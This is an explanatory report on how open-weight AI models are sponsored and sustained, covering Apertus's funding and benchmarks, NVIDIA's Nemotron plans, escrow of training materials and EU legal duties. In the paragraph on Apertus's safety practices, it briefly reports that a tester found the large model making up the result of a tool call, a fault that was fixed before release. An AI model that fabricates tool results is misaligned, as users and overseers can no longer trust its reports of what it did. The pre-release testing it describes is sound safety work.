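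A foundation or community could also collect training data for everyone to use. OpenWALDO, which started in August 2026, aims to do this under open source governance, though a single company, Ctrl IQ, sponsors it (SiliconANGLE's *OpenWALDO launches to build collaborative community for open-source AI* (2026)). A shared collection would save a new sponsor some work, but the sponsor would still have to pay for training.

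None of these projects governs a major base model. The closest examples in 2026 are Marin, a fully open model family that Lambert lists under the non-profit Open Athena, and Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium trains.

### What Switzerland gets from Apertus

Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). In September 2025 they released the first version, two models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. For version 1.5, released in July 2026, they trained the smaller model on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger one on another 2 trillion, and added the ability to understand images and sound. They publish the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code and data recipes.

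Apertus has several sources of support. The ETH Board, which oversees ETH Zurich and EPFL, gave the wider Swiss AI Initiative 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028 (ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*). CSCS contributed more than 10 million GPU-hours to Apertus and related research, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would be worth $20 million, about what Arcee paid to train one model. SwissCommunity's *Apertus Switzerland offers the world a Romansh speaking AI model* gives a figure of 10 million francs for Apertus, but it comes from a critic, not from an official budget.

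Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the main training runs for the new version took about 2 million GPU-hours, while the whole project was allocated 9 million, which also had to cover experiments, later training stages and evaluation. A government that budgeted only for the main runs could therefore run out of computing time long before it had a finished model.

Xu and colleagues also compared Apertus with other models. These scores are percentages, with step-by-step "thinking" turned off:

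| Test | Apertus 1.5 70B | EuroLLM 22B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56.4 | 49.1 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 81.9 |
| MATH-500 | 64.0 | 43.2 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 89.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.3 | 51.6 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 96.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.8 | 71.2 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA | 69.8 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 74.3 |

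Apertus clearly beats EuroLLM, a European consortium's model, but it cannot yet replace the best company models. Meta's Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, 19 months before Apertus 1.5, still scores higher on 17 of the 19 tests in this comparison. For most purposes, users unhappy with Meta's retreat would have done better to keep their old Llama model than to switch to Apertus.

Apertus is more useful where companies have little reason to invest. Bilingual raters scored translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, and rated the small Apertus model at 77 out of 100 and EuroLLM at 3.5. The small Apertus model also followed instructions better than Qwen3.5-9B. But *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports just over four million downloads in the first year, and Qwen averages more than that in a day, according to Hugging Face's figures.

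Apertus has safety practices that most company models lack. The team publishes a charter of the principles it trains the models to follow, so outsiders can check whether the models behave as intended. A month before releasing version 1.5, it also let 15 organisations test the weights. One of them, OnPrem.ai, traced a fault that let the large model make up the result of a tool call, and the team fixed it before the release. However, Apertus's example doesn't oblige Alibaba or Meta to do the same.

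### Whether public money pays for the next version

CSCS (2026) says the Apertus team plans regular updates over the coming years. But the ETH Board's grant runs only to 2028, and Apertus shares the supercomputer with other research. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* puts computing for all the Initiative's 2026 projects at 10 to 20 million GPU-hours. During work on version 1.5, another project needed the entire machine for about two weeks, and Apertus could train only at night and on weekends.

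In 2022 the BigScience workshop, an earlier public project with more than 1,000 researchers, released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. French research agencies provided computing worth an estimated €3 million. The workshop had a fixed end date, and no successor of similar size followed. BLOOM's users kept the weights but had to find newer models elsewhere.

Singapore has tried a cheaper approach. In 2023 it announced a S$70 million programme that included SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. The team trained its first models from scratch, but built later ones on company models such as Gemma and Qwen. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that adapting an existing model still gives a government full control over the adapted weights. However, Singapore has no say over future versions of Qwen.

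Training from scratch also leaves some dependence on companies. The supercomputer used to train Apertus has 10,752 NVIDIA GPUs, according to *Apertus* (2025). *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) says that technical support from NVIDIA and the computer maker HPE was instrumental. SATW's *Compliant by design* adds that Switzerland was lucky to have bought its chips before the US government restricted their export.

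The Apertus team also relied on Alibaba, whose Qwen model it used to judge whether answers followed the charter. Letting Apertus criticise its own answers had worked better for this purpose, but lowered its maths scores by about 3%. The team could therefore manage without Qwen if it accepted slightly lower maths scores, but managing without NVIDIA would be much harder.

If the Swiss government stopped paying for Apertus, another group could continue from the published checkpoints and data, which it couldn't do with Qwen. New funding might come from Current AI, a partnership founded in 2025 that is raising $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to proprietary AI. Its first chatbot already runs on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*.

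### Whether NVIDIA spreads the dependence or moves it

NVIDIA has far more money than any of these public programmes. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that, according to a financial filing, the company plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, and that executives confirmed the plans to *WIRED*. Gee describes the same figure as a commitment.

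According to AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, the $26 billion is the value of cloud computing contracts through 2031, and the stated uses are research and development and DGX Cloud, NVIDIA's own cloud service. NVIDIA can use this computing for open models, but also for other research or paying customers, so the filing does not seem to commit the whole sum to open models.

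NVIDIA also set up the Nemotron Coalition, whose members share research, data and computing to develop its open models. The first members include Black Forest Labs, Cursor and LangChain, according to The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia*. In NVIDIA's announcement, Cursor promises to contribute evaluation datasets and what it has learned about the performance real users need. These contributions give Cursor some influence on the next model and may improve the model's safety tests. But NVIDIA will probably keep control over the release as long as it supplies most of the computing.

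Whether a coalition can survive losing a sponsor depends partly on how evenly its members split the cost. Suppose five companies share the $20 million cost of a training run. If each pays $4 million and one leaves, the other four have to pay $5 million each. If NVIDIA pays $12 million and the other four pay $2 million each, NVIDIA's exit would force them to pay two and a half times as much. The second coalition probably wouldn't survive that, even though it has as many members as the first.

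The commercial motive is clear from an NVIDIA conference document that quotes the consultancy Bain: "Open ecosystems drive hardware adoption." But companies and governments that rely on Nemotron to avoid depending on Alibaba would depend on NVIDIA for both their chips and their model.

Nemotron makes the supply of open models more secure because it adds a well-funded American model family that a Chinese export ban wouldn't affect. But a coalition centred on NVIDIA doesn't protect against NVIDIA withdrawing. Lu and colleagues advise governments to diversify their GPUs, technical experts and energy suppliers as well as their software vendors. Several of these researchers have worked on SEA-LION or Apertus, so they presumably know how hard it is to diversify.

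### Promises a sponsor could make

Software companies often promise to support a version for a set number of years. A model sponsor could similarly promise to keep the files online, publish corrections for serious safety faults and give a year's notice before it closes a series. Notice would have helped Llama 4's users plan for the 18-month wait that followed.

A public promise is easy to break, as Redis showed when it abandoned the licence it had promised to keep. A contract with paying customers is stronger because the customers can sue. An irrevocable licence is better still for models already released. The Apache licence is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. Lambert notes that the terms for the first three generations of Gemma, by contrast, allowed Google to restrict use remotely. Google moved Gemma 4 to the Apache licence.

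A sponsor could also deposit its training materials with a trustee, who would release them if the sponsor stopped. Businesses already make such arrangements, called escrow, for the source code of important software. For a model, the deposit would need to contain:

- the training code and data, or instructions for rebuilding the data;
- the weights from before and after safety training;
- the optimiser state, a record that allows training to continue smoothly;
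- notes on failed experiments and known faults.

Model checkpoints are cheap to store. A checkpoint of the large Apertus model takes up 132 gigabytes, or about 1.2 terabytes with its optimiser state. At the same ratio, a Kimi K3 checkpoint with its optimiser state would take up about 50 terabytes. Storing it would cost about $1,000 a month, assuming a monthly price of $20 per terabyte.

Persuading sponsors to deposit their training recipes and data is a bigger problem. Alibaba and Meta still sell closed models, and their recipes would help rivals even after the companies stopped releasing weights. Copyright may also prevent them from handing over some of the data. A start-up that fears bankruptcy has less to lose, and its customers have more reason to insist that it deposit these materials. Even with the materials available, somebody would have to pay for the next training run.

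Archived copies are easier to arrange because they need only a licence that allows sharing. A national library or university could keep the weights of widely used models, along with their checksums, documentation and the software to run them. This would protect old experiments and products if a sponsor deleted its files, as Runway did. But archivists would need a policy for dangerous models, since a public archive would make it even harder to limit their spread.

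### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 53 requires a provider to:

1. write technical documentation for regulators and keep it up to date;
2. give companies that build on the model the information they need;
3. have a policy for complying with copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but they still have to fulfil the other two. The summary doesn't have to include the data itself, so it gives outsiders much less than Apertus does.

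Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, an open-weight model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Muse Spark Open's revenue threshold would therefore probably disqualify it, while Muse Glimmer's Apache licence is no obstacle.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which, as Constantin notes, is where a frontier release lands. The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

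operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The large Apertus model took about 6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion, or 7 × 10²⁴, operations to train, which is below the threshold. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens.

Above the threshold, Article 55 requires providers to test the model, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties limit a sponsor's power over safety norms, because it can't choose to skip the tests. But they don't give users a right to another model. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but it can't use the Act to make a sponsor keep a useful one available.

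The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices on the EU market, has special rules for "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, typically foundations, that support open source software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. Article 24 requires stewards to have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that they are involved in the software's development. The Act exempts stewards from fines.

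Article 24 does not require a steward to keep the software going, so a steward may stop, even though the Act defines a steward as an organisation that ensures the software's "viability". It is also unclear whether the Act treats model weights as software if someone publishes them without a program to run them.

Manufacturers face stricter rules. Once the main rules take effect in December 2027, manufacturers will generally have to handle vulnerabilities in their products for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If Alibaba stops releasing models, a company that sells an accounting program with a Qwen model inside will still have to deal with the program's security flaws, including those in components it got from others. Five years is longer than Llama has existed, so before the company sells the first copy, it should have a plan for replacing the model.

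Neither law therefore requires a sponsor to keep developing a model it has given away.

### What users can do themselves

Keeping a local copy of a model's weights is the cheapest protection. At two bytes per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up 54 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Users should also save the licence, a checksum, their own training examples and the software that runs the model. A large model does not always need a cluster. In tests before the release of Apertus 1.5, OnPrem.ai compressed the 70-billion-parameter model to 49 gibibytes to run on a single GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory.

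A copy doesn't help someone who needs a newer model. For that, a user can run a switching test, which checks in advance whether another family would do the job. The firm that sorts invoices might proceed as follows:

1. Collect 500 real invoices and record the correct result for each.
2. Run them through the current model and two models from other sponsors.
3. Compare the errors, speed and cost.
4. Repeat the test whenever the firm or one of the sponsors changes its model.

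If each invoice uses 5,000 tokens, the whole test processes 7.5 million tokens, which costs $7.50 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Staff time costs far more, since someone has to check the 500 results and adapt the instructions to each model.

If a model scores 90% on a test of 500 invoices, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. A test that size would reveal that a replacement model gets a fifth of invoices wrong, but would probably miss a serious mistake that occurs once in 10,000. A hospital would need a much larger test, and probably a period in which both models run side by side.

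Small technical differences can also distort the result. Xu and colleagues warn that scores change with the prompt format, the answer length limit and the program that extracts the answer. Response time also depends on the hosting company. When they sent the same requests to six deployments of Apertus, the average reply time ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 seconds. A firm that plans to change hosts as well as models should test the combination it would use.

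Gee argues that switching costs for paid APIs are practically zero. That is plausible for a simple chatbot, but less so for a company that has fine-tuned a model or built agents around its behavior. In Mozilla's survey, half the developers used both open and closed models, so many have some experience with alternatives. But they may use the two for different jobs, and the survey doesn't show whether one could replace the other. A quarter of developers named maintenance and updates as a problem with open models, which suggests many would struggle to keep a second model ready.

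Chinese export limits could affect both Qwen and DeepSeek, so a firm that uses Qwen would be safer with Gemma or Nemotron as a fallback, even if they do the job slightly less well. Researchers can likewise include at least one model family from another sponsor in their safety tests, ideally one that doesn't share a base model or training data with the first.
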